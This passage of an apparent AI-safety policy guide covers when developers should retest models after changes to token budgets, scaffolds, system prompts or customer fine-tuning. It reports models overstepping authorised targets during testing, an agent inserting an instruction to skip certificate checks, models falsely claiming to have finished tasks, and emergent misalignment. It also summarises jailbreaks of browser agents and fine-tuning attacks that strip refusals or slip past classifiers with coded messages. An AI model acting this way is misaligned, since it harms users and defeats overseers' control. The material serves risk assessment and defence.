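| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 points |
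| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 points |
| AISI hacking tasks | 10 million | 50 million | About 8% of tasks solved only at the higher budget |
| AISI hacking tasks, 80% time horizon | 2.5 million | 50 million | From about 2 hours to 14 hours |

A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take an expert. The sevenfold increase in the last row is an estimate for the best models of mid-2026.

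Extra computing time helps more on some tasks than others. AISI suggests that it helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or testing an attack, and little where feedback is weak. Hacking is therefore the dangerous ability most likely to improve with more computing time. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, all ten models tested on AISI's hacking puzzles were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

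The gains are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, and each doubling adds about 5.4 points. A developer who tested only at 2 million tokens could place such a model well below a threshold that it would cross at 50 million.

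A small token limit affects results most on long tasks. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. An expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Every model would have failed a test that stopped at 10 million, however close some were to completing it.

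A budget that was adequate for last year's model may also be too small for this year's. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. AISI estimated that, for models released over the past year, progress in hacking was about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

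These results have limits. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of the model's submissions was correct, even if it later submitted a wrong answer. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most tests. On the hacking tasks, the model received automatic confirmation when it succeeded, which is realistic for many attacks but not for most other dangers. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

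Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates cases where a model uses more tokens on the same task from cases where it attempts longer tasks. Only the first case shows what a bigger budget adds, so a developer should compare budgets on a fixed set of tasks.

### Recording the budget

A developer should publish the computing budget with every dangerous-capability score. The record should include the tokens allowed per attempt, the number of attempts, the effort setting, any compaction, whether the model learned that it had succeeded, and the actual cost of the runs.

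The effort setting belongs in this record because Anthropic's system cards include tests run at different settings, and a reader who compared scores across cards without checking could mistake the effect of extra effort for a better model. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic ran those tests at default effort with the model's usual thinking mode off, but gave it a separate tool for reasoning in long tasks. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the coding scores in the later Fable 5 card are mostly averages of five trials at maximum effort, and that accuracy rose as the model thought for longer.

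A curve of scores against budget is more useful than a single score because it shows what both someone with little money and a well-funded group could do. The simplest method is to run the model once at a large budget and record when it solves each task. METR cautions that the results can differ from those of separate runs at each budget, because an agent may choose a different strategy for a week-long run than for a day-long one. The developer should tell the model its budget and check a few points on the curve with separate runs.

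Low token limits are still useful for tracking progress. AISI kept its limit at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time, because without the limit the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. But evaluators should not use a score obtained this way to decide whether a model is below a capability threshold.

### Estimating what a user could spend

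Next, the developer needs to estimate how much computing time a determined user could buy. List prices are a poor guide. In *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, Crosley calculates that 100 million tokens would cost $12,500 at Mythos Preview's output price, and notes that this is a ceiling because input is cheaper. Claude Opus's prices were a fifth of Mythos Preview's, so the same calculation gives $2,500. But a run of that length with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An estimate based on output prices would have been almost 30 times too high, making an attack look much less affordable than it was.

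Suppose the developer plans for an attacker with $10,000. At $85 a run, that pays for about 117 runs. A model that succeeded 2% of the time would have a 91% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. A budget of $10,000 may be reasonable for a criminal group, but a government could spend millions, so the developer should choose a separate budget for each kind of attacker it considers.

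Sometimes a run costs so little that money is no obstacle. Constantin reports that on AISI's Zero Energy range, the median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. At such prices, a spending limit would protect almost nobody, and the case for release has to rest on the safeguards.

### Testing above the product's limit

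The developer should then test well above customers' current limit. If the product allows 10 million tokens per run, a developer that has tested up to 100 million can later raise the limit to 50 million without repeating its capability tests. It also learns what could happen if a customer found a way around the limit.

To judge whether the tested budget is large enough, the developer can check whether the score is still rising at the end. McFadyen and colleagues measure this as

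growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2,

which gives the number of points the model would gain from a tenfold increase if the trend continued. They treat anything below one point as weak growth. Suppose a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million. Its growth is 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 points. If the threshold is 50%, the model is below it today but would probably cross it at 500 million tokens. The developer should either run that test or apply the safeguards for the higher level.

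A flat curve is reassuring only if the test setup allowed the model to make good use of the extra tokens. Poor compaction, a time limit or a bad set of tools can also flatten the curve. AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets", which would show when a model has stopped solving new tasks, and methods for predicting the results of large runs from smaller ones. Until such methods are reliable, a developer who cannot afford a large test should treat the model's score as a lower bound.

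Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs on its hacking tasks cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. The total grows because a good estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each. A developer can save money by running every task with a moderate budget, then using the largest budget only for the tasks the model failed.

### Events that reopen the assessment

The EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter* suggests using inference compute as a trigger point for re-evaluation. A developer that does this can take the threshold from its test record.

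| Event | When to retest | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Larger budget | A customer can make a longer run than any in the tests | The developer tested up to 50 million tokens, and the product limit rises to 100 million |
| Lower price | The attacker's assumed funds now buy more attempts than the assessment covered | The price per run falls from $100 to $20 |
| New effort setting | The setting is higher than any in the tests, or runs several agents at once | The developer tested "high" and now offers "max" |

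A price cut is the easiest of these to overlook, because the sales team may make it without consulting anyone who works on safety. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of completing an attack and each attempt costs $100. An attacker with $10,000 can make 100 attempts, with a 39% chance of at least one success. If the price falls to $20, the attacker can make 500 attempts with the same money, and the chance rises to 92%. The developer would have to redo the risk analysis, but it would not need to run new capability tests, because the success rate per attempt is unchanged.

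A new effort setting or a longer run calls for new capability tests. The developer can begin with a light-touch evaluation on the tasks that the model failed at the old computing budget, and move to a full assessment if the results come close to a threshold.

### Users who can make many calls

A provider can limit the length of a run, but it can't easily limit a customer's total spending. Someone who reaches the limit can start another run, open another account or pay for a larger plan. If the weights are public, the developer can't limit either. On this view, a test at the product's limit understates the risk, because a serious attacker would keep going.

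A limit on each run still makes some attacks harder, because ten runs of 3 million tokens are not equivalent to one run of 30 million if the task needs a long chain of steps. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget among ten attempts, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short attempts did better than one long one only when the total budget was at least 23 million tokens. Newer models tended to gain less from separate attempts, because they made better use of a single long run.

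But a user can often join short runs by saving the files and a summary from one run and giving them to the next, which compaction does automatically. A hacker can also reuse passwords stolen in an earlier session. The objection is therefore largely right. The product's limit slows an attacker down, and the provider's monitoring may detect thousands of failed attacks, but neither reduces what the model can do. The developer should count both as safeguards and test whether they still work when an attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts.

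The objection does not require developers to test with unlimited budgets, because beyond some point an attacker would get more for the money by hiring people. METR calls this point the expenditure horizon, which is the highest budget at which an AI agent still does at least as well as humans who spend the same amount. If an expert charged $150 an hour, the 20 hours of work in The Last Ones would cost $3,000, or about as much as 35 of the $85 runs. A model that needed far more than that to succeed would add little to what a criminal could already do by hiring an expert.

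This ceiling works only if the attacker could hire the experts. A skilled hacker may be available for a few thousand dollars, but few biologists would help make a weapon at any price, so for biological weapons the developer should test at spending levels far above the cost of the equivalent human work.

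## Giving the model new tools, scaffolds or instructions

A developer can also make a released model more capable, or more dangerous, by changing the software around it. A model on its own only produces text, and a scaffold, also called a harness, turns that text into actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model does the reasoning while the harness runs the tools, stores memories, enforces limits and logs each step. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of tools, the model outputs a request for a command or a web page, and the harness carries out the request and sends back the result. This loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the loop reaches a limit.

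### Capability and reach

Capability is whether the model can complete a task, while reach is which outside systems it can affect and with what permissions. A model that can fill in a payment form correctly is capable of making a payment, but it has the reach to do so only once someone connects it to a bank account. Most new tools, scaffolds and instructions affect both, in different proportions.

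| Addition | Capability | Reach | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Finds current information | Websites and online forms | Obey an instruction that a stranger planted in a page |
| Code execution | Checks its own work | Files and networks open to the program | Delete data or attack the wrong machine |
| Computer control | Uses programs made for people | Everything the logged-in user can open | Approve the wrong purchase |
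| Memory | Builds on earlier sessions | Later sessions, possibly with other data | Repeat an error for weeks |
| Connector to email or payments | Little change | Other people's data and money | Send something that nobody can recall |
| Better agent loop | Completes longer tasks | No direct change | Take many wrong steps before anyone looks |

Code execution is the hardest of these to account for, because a model that can run code can make more tools for itself. A list of the tools that the developer connected would not include them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that testers gave the model an isolated computer on which to play puzzle games. For a maze with guards, the model wrote a navigation program, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and a script that checked its predictions against the game.

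Some capability thresholds assume tools, so a test without tools cannot rule them out. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes a "tool-augmented model". One way for a model to reach the top biological tier is to complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a threat without human help when connected to tools and equipment.

The systems a model can access determine how much harm a given mistake can do. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. Without the safeguards used in production, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but on a single test modelled on a known incident. A developer that also restricts which machines the agent can contact doesn't have to rely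 on the model staying within its target in every other situation.

### Measuring the gain in training compute

Researchers were trying to measure the effect of tools and scaffolds well before today's agents. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain", a measure much like Anthropic's effective compute. Suppose a model trained with C operations scores 60% with a browser, and C′ is the amount of training that it would have needed to score 60% without one. Then

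compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C.

The method puts improvements on different benchmarks into one unit.

They took their data from published papers, so most of their figures are lower bounds. For instance, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, did better on some benchmarks than GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train. On those benchmarks, the gain from tools was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

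| Technique | Type of test | Gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Facts, mathematics and dates | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT (a web browser) | Answering questions | More than 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to think step by step | Many benchmarks | More than 9 | None | About 10 times |
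| LATS (an agent loop) | Programming | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |

Most techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, which is more than the fourfold rise in effective compute that triggered a full assessment under Anthropic's 2025 policy, although Anthropic's measure left tools out. The gains are narrower than those from extra training, however. For example, a calculator helps with arithmetic but not biology. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, but thought the estimates as a group gave a fair idea of the typical benefit. They suggested a safety buffer below the hazardous level of ability.

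The method works poorly for a frontier model because estimating C′ requires a larger model that does equally well without the tool, and there may not be one. Researchers now mostly run the same model under two scaffolds and report both scores.

### The same model under different scaffolds

The clearest comparisons come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses two setups. The standard setup is the same for every company's models, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The second setup, called the "provider adapter", uses features designed by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long histories.

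*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Other models show gaps of similar size or larger.

| Model | Simpler setup | Richer setup | What the richer setup added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Provider adapter |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | Provider adapter |
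| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Provider adapter |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | Retained reasoning and summaries |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% | 77.5% | Memory, skills and tools that the system keeps revising |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1% | 38.2% | The same |

The figures for Sol come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which also explains the gain. In the official setup of the time, the software deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. With both problems fixed, Sol scored about three times as high and wrote a sixth as many tokens.

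The last two rows come from *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026). Memory alone raised Opus 4.8's score from 43.3% to 59.3%, and skills and tools added the rest of the gain. For Terra, memory added less than five points, while skills and tools added more than twelve, so a developer can't assume that a feature will help two models equally.

Better scaffolding is also different from a larger token budget. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, including "none". On the standard setup, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. The best standard run cost about $26,000, while the best adapter run cost $19,000.

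A scaffold can matter more than a new version of the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra with the standard setup, while switching GPT-6.2 Astra to the adapter added 29.7 points. Comparing scores from different setups can therefore be very misleading. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is 92 points above the 7.8% that Sol scored on the official leaderboard, but with the standard setup for both, the gain was 55 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing the higher figure. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the later 100% without mentioning the setup.

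Outsiders can produce gains of this size too. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% on the standard setup. NVIDIA reports 100% for the same model inside its AVO agent system, and the Strands Agents team reports 99.95% with its open-source toolkit. The scaffold in *VISTA* (2026) got a perfect score on the 25 public games. Part of the difference may come from the public games being easier, since Sol also did better on them than on the leaderboard.

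Such scores can overstate the model's own ability. The Decoder reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-built scaffold, scored 97.1% on a game that the scaffold's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so much of the skill was evidently the designers'. Scaffolds may also fail to transfer between models. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), AI agents built scaffolds for coding. With GLM 5.3, the scaffold built by GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.435 and the one built by DeepSeek scored 0.094. With MiniMax M3, the order reversed. Sol's scaffold scored 0.072 and DeepSeek's scored 0.366, mainly because Sol's scaffold accepted the model's false claims that it had finished. Each of these scores is based on a few tasks, but the reversal has an identifiable cause.

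Puzzle games don't test dangerous abilities either, but an agent breaking into a network also has to remember what it has tried, and an attacker can design a scaffold for one kind of target, just as the scaffold in The Decoder's example was designed for one game. The relevant score for a risk assessment is the best one a user could plausibly get. The standard setup is still useful as a regression test because it stays the same from one version to the next.

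### Instructions: the Grok incidents of 2025

Staff can change a system prompt in minutes, without training the model or giving it new tools. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, went wrong three times in 2025 because of such changes.

In February, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking for approval, and the company reversed it.

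On May 14 Grok began replying to unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt early that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

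In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's apology, an update to the code around the model had restored old instructions, which were active for 16 hours. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI found the lines responsible by removing instructions and observing the effect. It said the fault was independent of the underlying language model, then deleted the old code and promised to publish the new prompt.

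A review rule for prompts, like the one xAI adopted in May, might not have caught the July fault, because the change was to the code that assembled the prompt. The developer needs to log and test the complete text that reaches the model. Publishing the prompt helps outsiders if the published version is the one in use.

Tools and instructions can also interact. Days later, xAI reported that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" posts. When asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's. xAI changed the prompt to correct both behaviors. A test of the prompt without web search would have missed them.

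Some agents now write their own standing instructions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent could edit another's instructions to improve its results. Some of the test tasks used untrusted security certificates, so the first agent added an instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further improvement on clean tests. A log filled in by employees would have missed this change. If an agent can save instructions or memories, the developer should automatically record what it saves and periodically rerun the safeguard tests on an agent that has been in use for some time.

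### How to retest

A developer can handle a new tool, scaffold or prompt in five steps:

1. **List the tools and permissions in the assessed configuration.** "Browser" is too vague. The entry should state whether the model can submit forms, whose accounts it uses, which networks it can contact, what it remembers and which actions need a person's approval.
2. **Compare the new configuration with that list.** If the earlier tests included an equally powerful tool, the capability result still holds. A model that has already passed through testing with an unrestricted terminal gains nothing dangerous from a calculator.
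3. **Test the model with each new tool connected, then with all of them together.** The tasks and token budgets should match those of the earlier tests. The developer should try more than one scaffold, because a poor result may be the scaffold's fault.
4. **Rerun the safeguard tests on the agent.** These should include harmful tasks divided into innocent-looking steps and hostile instructions hidden in web pages, files and emails.
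5. **Test for harmful mistakes.** The testers give the agent tasks that it cannot complete within its permissions, and count how often it exceeds them or does something irreversible.

The fourth step is necessary because developers have often trained refusals on conversations, where the harmful request comes in one message and the answer is text. An agent instead receives a goal and a series of tool results, and its output is an action. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) found that models which refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as browser agents. An agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks when people reworded the requests. Those models are old and newer ones may do much better, but a chat test is not evidence that they do.

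The tests also have to cover the version customers get. TecStudio reports that OpenAI made changes to GPT-6.2 Astra in the last days before launch, after some early users had tried it. It cites an OpenAI employee as saying that no new tests took place in between.

The table gives a reasonable set of triggers.

| Event | Capability tests | Safeguard tests | Risk analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool more powerful than any in the earlier tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
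| Wider permission, such as sending email as well as reading it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removal of a human approval step | No | Yes | Yes |
| New memory system or agent loop | Yes | Yes | If results change or people check less often |
| Edited system prompt | Light-touch | Yes | If results change |

The second and third events are easy to miss because they don't change any capability score. Giving the model permission to send email may take only one checkbox, but it lets an instruction planted in a customer's inbox spread to everyone in the address book.

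### When another company builds the scaffold

Companies often connect new models to their own scaffolds immediately. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra quotes a customer that was putting the model into the coding agent Devin the same day. Neither the developer nor the deployer, the company that offers a product like Devin, can do all the retesting.

The developer can argue that it cannot test thousands of products it never sees. It doesn't know which accounts a deployer has connected or whether a person approves each payment. The deployer chose those connections and profits from them. If the developer had to approve every integration, it would delay harmless software.

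The deployer can reply that it cannot test for dangerous capabilities. It usually has no version of the model without refusals, no biologists or specialist hackers, and no knowledge of how close the model was to a threshold. A small firm may have no one who could interpret a cyber evaluation, and the provider's terms may restrict benchmarking. The deployer also bought a model that the developer had presented as safe to release.

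The developer and the deployer are both right about what they can't do, so it is sensible to divide responsibility by capability and reach. The developer should be responsible for capability, which means testing with the strongest scaffolds it can build or obtain, including public ones such as Strands Agents, and publishing the tools and permissions its tests covered. If a deployer's scaffold makes the model more capable than the tests showed, the developer has to retest, because other users could build something similar.

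The deployer should be responsible for what the model can access and do in its product. It should limit the model's permissions, require approval for irreversible actions, and test whether the product follows planted instructions or makes harmful mistakes. It should repeat those tests when the developer changes the model.

The law supports the first half of this division better than the second. Under the EU code, the developer's duty to reassess covers integrations by other companies, but the laws in California and New York do not bind companies that only build on someone else's model. OpenAI's examples of reasons to update a Model Report do not include integrations by customers.

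Developers could fill part of this gap by writing contracts that require deployers to notify them before connecting a model to equipment or systems that the published tests did not cover, such as a DNA synthesiser or the controls of a power grid. In those few cases, the developer and deployer should jointly test the combined system before anyone uses it, because the tool may supply the step that the model could not previously perform.

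## Opening fine-tuning to customers

Many providers let customers train a model further on their own material, usually to teach it a company's style, documents or procedures. This fine-tuning leaves the original model unchanged and creates new versions, each available to the customer who trained it, whereas a developer's own update changes the model everyone uses. The developer has not assessed these new versions, which may refuse fewer requests than the original, behave differently or be able to do more.

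### What the customer supplies and what comes back

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads a file of prompts, each with the answer the model should give. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the file needs at least 10 examples, and 50 is a good starting point. The provider adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely, saves a checkpoint (a usable copy of the model) after each pass through the file, and runs safety checks. If the model passes, the customer can call it through the API, but the weights stay on the provider's servers. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes low-rank adaptation, which costs less because it trains only a small subset of the parameters.

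Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the example answers with a grader, a program that scores whatever the model produces. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the process:

1. The customer uploads up to 50,000 practice tasks, a smaller test set and a grader.
2. OpenAI automatically screens both sets of tasks.
3. The model attempts each task several times, and the grader scores every attempt.
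4. The training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, then moves on to more tasks.
5. OpenAI saves checkpoints along the way and keeps the three with the best test scores.
6. OpenAI runs safety checks on the finished model, and the customer can use it if it passes.

In OpenAI's example, a model learns to answer questions about a company's security policy. Half the score depends on whether its verdict is correct, and the other half on another model's rating of its explanation. An answer with the right verdict and an explanation rated 0.75 scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875. The customer can train the model this way without writing out the reasoning behind a good answer, as long as a program can recognise one.

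### Who offers fine-tuning

Developers of closed models have mostly opened older or smaller ones to fine-tuning, and OpenAI is shutting down its fine-tuning service. Under the schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, new customers lost access in May 2026, and nobody will be able to start a training job after January 6, 2027. In May 2026, however, Microsoft (2026) made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available to customers it approves.

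The table's information on Google comes from StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026). Its information on Anthropic comes from Shankaran, founder of the software company CallSphere, who reports that Claude 3 Haiku is still the only Claude model customers can fine-tune. The last two rows come from AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) and Together AI's *Together Post-Training*.

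| Provider | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, existing customers only | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | o4-mini, which was due to shut down on October 23, 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, some open models | o4-mini; GPT-5 with approval |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 2.5 series | Not listed |
| Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | None |
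| Amazon SageMaker AI | Open models, including gpt-oss-120b | The same |
| Together AI | Open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi | The same |

Some newer services give customers much more control. With Tinker, customers write their own training loop and rewards. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) compares Tinker to the tools that frontier developers use internally. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) introduced a private preview of reinforcement learning on a company's own data and processes.

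### Why opening access is a trigger

Opening fine-tuning leaves the base weights unchanged, but it can greatly increase the number of models in service. If the developer of the hypothetical coding model opens fine-tuning and 200 companies each train five versions, the developer will be serving 1,001 models but will have assessed only the original.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning, if they make the earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". A footnote adds that when OpenAI itself fine-tunes a model below the High threshold, the resulting model will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. That default is reasonable when OpenAI chose the training data, but it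 would be a poor one for models that customers fine-tune, because OpenAI knows much less about what the customers are trying to achieve.

### Weakened safeguards

Refusing is a learned behaviour, so further training can remove it. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, after which it complied with a wide range of harmful requests. Training on ordinary, harmless instructions also weakened its refusals, though less. Ten examples can be enough because a model that can already answer a harmful question only has to stop refusing. Microsoft tells customers that ten examples are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses, but that may be true only when a company wants to teach the model something new, such as a style.

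Providers have added checks since 2023, and researchers have found ways past some of them. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on examples that each looked harmless but together taught it a code. The model then acted on 99% of harmful instructions written in that code. The method evaded inspection of the training data, safety tests of the fine-tuned model, and classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs.

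Reinforcement learning can also make a model stop refusing unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) rewarded OpenAI's open model gpt-oss for complying with such requests, which removed almost all its refusals without necessarily reducing its scores on general benchmarks. Shankaran claims that fine-tuning cannot override the priorities in the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026. The experiments on other models give reason to doubt this, and the only Claude model offered for fine-tuning was released almost two years before that constitution.

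Training on a narrow task can also change seemingly unrelated behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and did not mention them. In ordinary conversation, the fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers to a selected set of open questions about 20% of the time. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the training prompts explained that the user wanted flawed code for a security class, so the intent implied by the examples seems to matter more than the code itself.

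A test of refusals could easily miss emergent misalignment, because the model still refused many harmful requests but offered harmful ideas unprompted. In one version of the experiment, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have seen normal behaviour. OpenAI researchers later produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning too, and found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could restore normal behaviour. This helps customers who cause the problem by accident, but it does not help a provider whose customer causes it on purpose.

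Fine-tuning cannot remove safeguards that operate outside the model, such as classifiers, monitoring and identity checks. However, the coded messages show that a fine-tuned model can help a user get around classifiers. The provider should apply these safeguards to fine-tuned models as strictly as to the original. In its risk analysis, it should assume that a determined customer can train away every refusal.

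### Added capability

Fine-tuning that only stops a model from refusing makes it no more capable than the helpful-only version, which the developer should already have tested. But if fine-tuning adds skill, the results for that version no longer hold either.

Supervised fine-tuning requires the customer to supply good answers, so a novice can teach the model little. Reinforcement fine-tuning requires only tasks and a way to score the model's answers, and the model may find methods the customer does not know. As with repeated attempts, this is a greater concern for hacking than for biology, where success is harder to check.

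OpenAI tells customers that reinforcement fine-tuning will not help if the model never succeeds at the task, but a low success rate may be enough. Suppose a model succeeds on 2% of attempts and the software samples eight answers to each task. The chance of at least one success per task is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. With 500 such tasks, the first pass would produce successes on about 75, and training on those successes should make later ones more common. A developer should therefore not treat a score of 2% as far below a threshold once customers can use reinforcement fine-tuning.

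Even a score of zero is not conclusive, because a customer can start with easier tasks and build on the result. Microsoft lets customers take OpenAI models they have already fine-tuned and fine-tune them again. As with the developer's own updates, the provider should compare the latest version with the original base model, not with the previous fine-tuned version.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

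The most detailed published test of this risk is by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI. Before the company released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. Anyone can modify a model whose weights are public, and the developer cannot withdraw it afterwards, so the team would have learned little about the worst case from testing only the released version.

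They imagined an attacker with technical skill, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing time. The attacker could collect specialised data but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To represent this attacker, the team used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software and trained gpt-oss in two fields:

- For biology, the model learned to use a web browser while it reasoned, and practised on expert questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The training also removed its refusals.
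- For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 hacking puzzles with a terminal and a browser. The team blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

The team compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High in both fields, and those of three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For some of the biology tests, the team also had scores from human experts.

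The training substantially improved the biology results, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still scored only one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, and lower on the other three. It also remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, its average was close to o3's and about 3 to 5 points above that of DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In general, it was slightly more capable in biology than any other open model.

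The training made little difference in cybersecurity. Scores on the professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Browsing helped in only 4% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches. Other methods, including supervised training on successful attempts by a stronger model, added no more than four percentage points.

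According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI then released the model.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and covered only some of the relevant skills, that their scaffolds were simple, and that more pre-training on biology might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning could not. They also did not fine-tune the other open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those and made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its competitors than it was. They warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could still bring open models to the High level.

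The biology result is a good reason to include fine-tuning in a threshold test, because the released model scored zero on one test by refusing to answer. The cybersecurity result is less useful today, because in 2025 the model lacked the general skills to benefit from specialised training, and current models have far more of those skills. GPT-6 Cyber scored six points higher than its base model on one hacking test after OpenAI trained it for security work.

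OpenAI relied on the study again in October 2025, when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of content-moderation models fine-tuned from gpt-oss. It applied the earlier worst-case results to these models because their training had added no biology or cybersecurity data. This was reasonable because OpenAI knew what was in the training data, but a provider could not reuse results this way for customers' models without knowing what was in the customers' training files.

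### What to do before opening access

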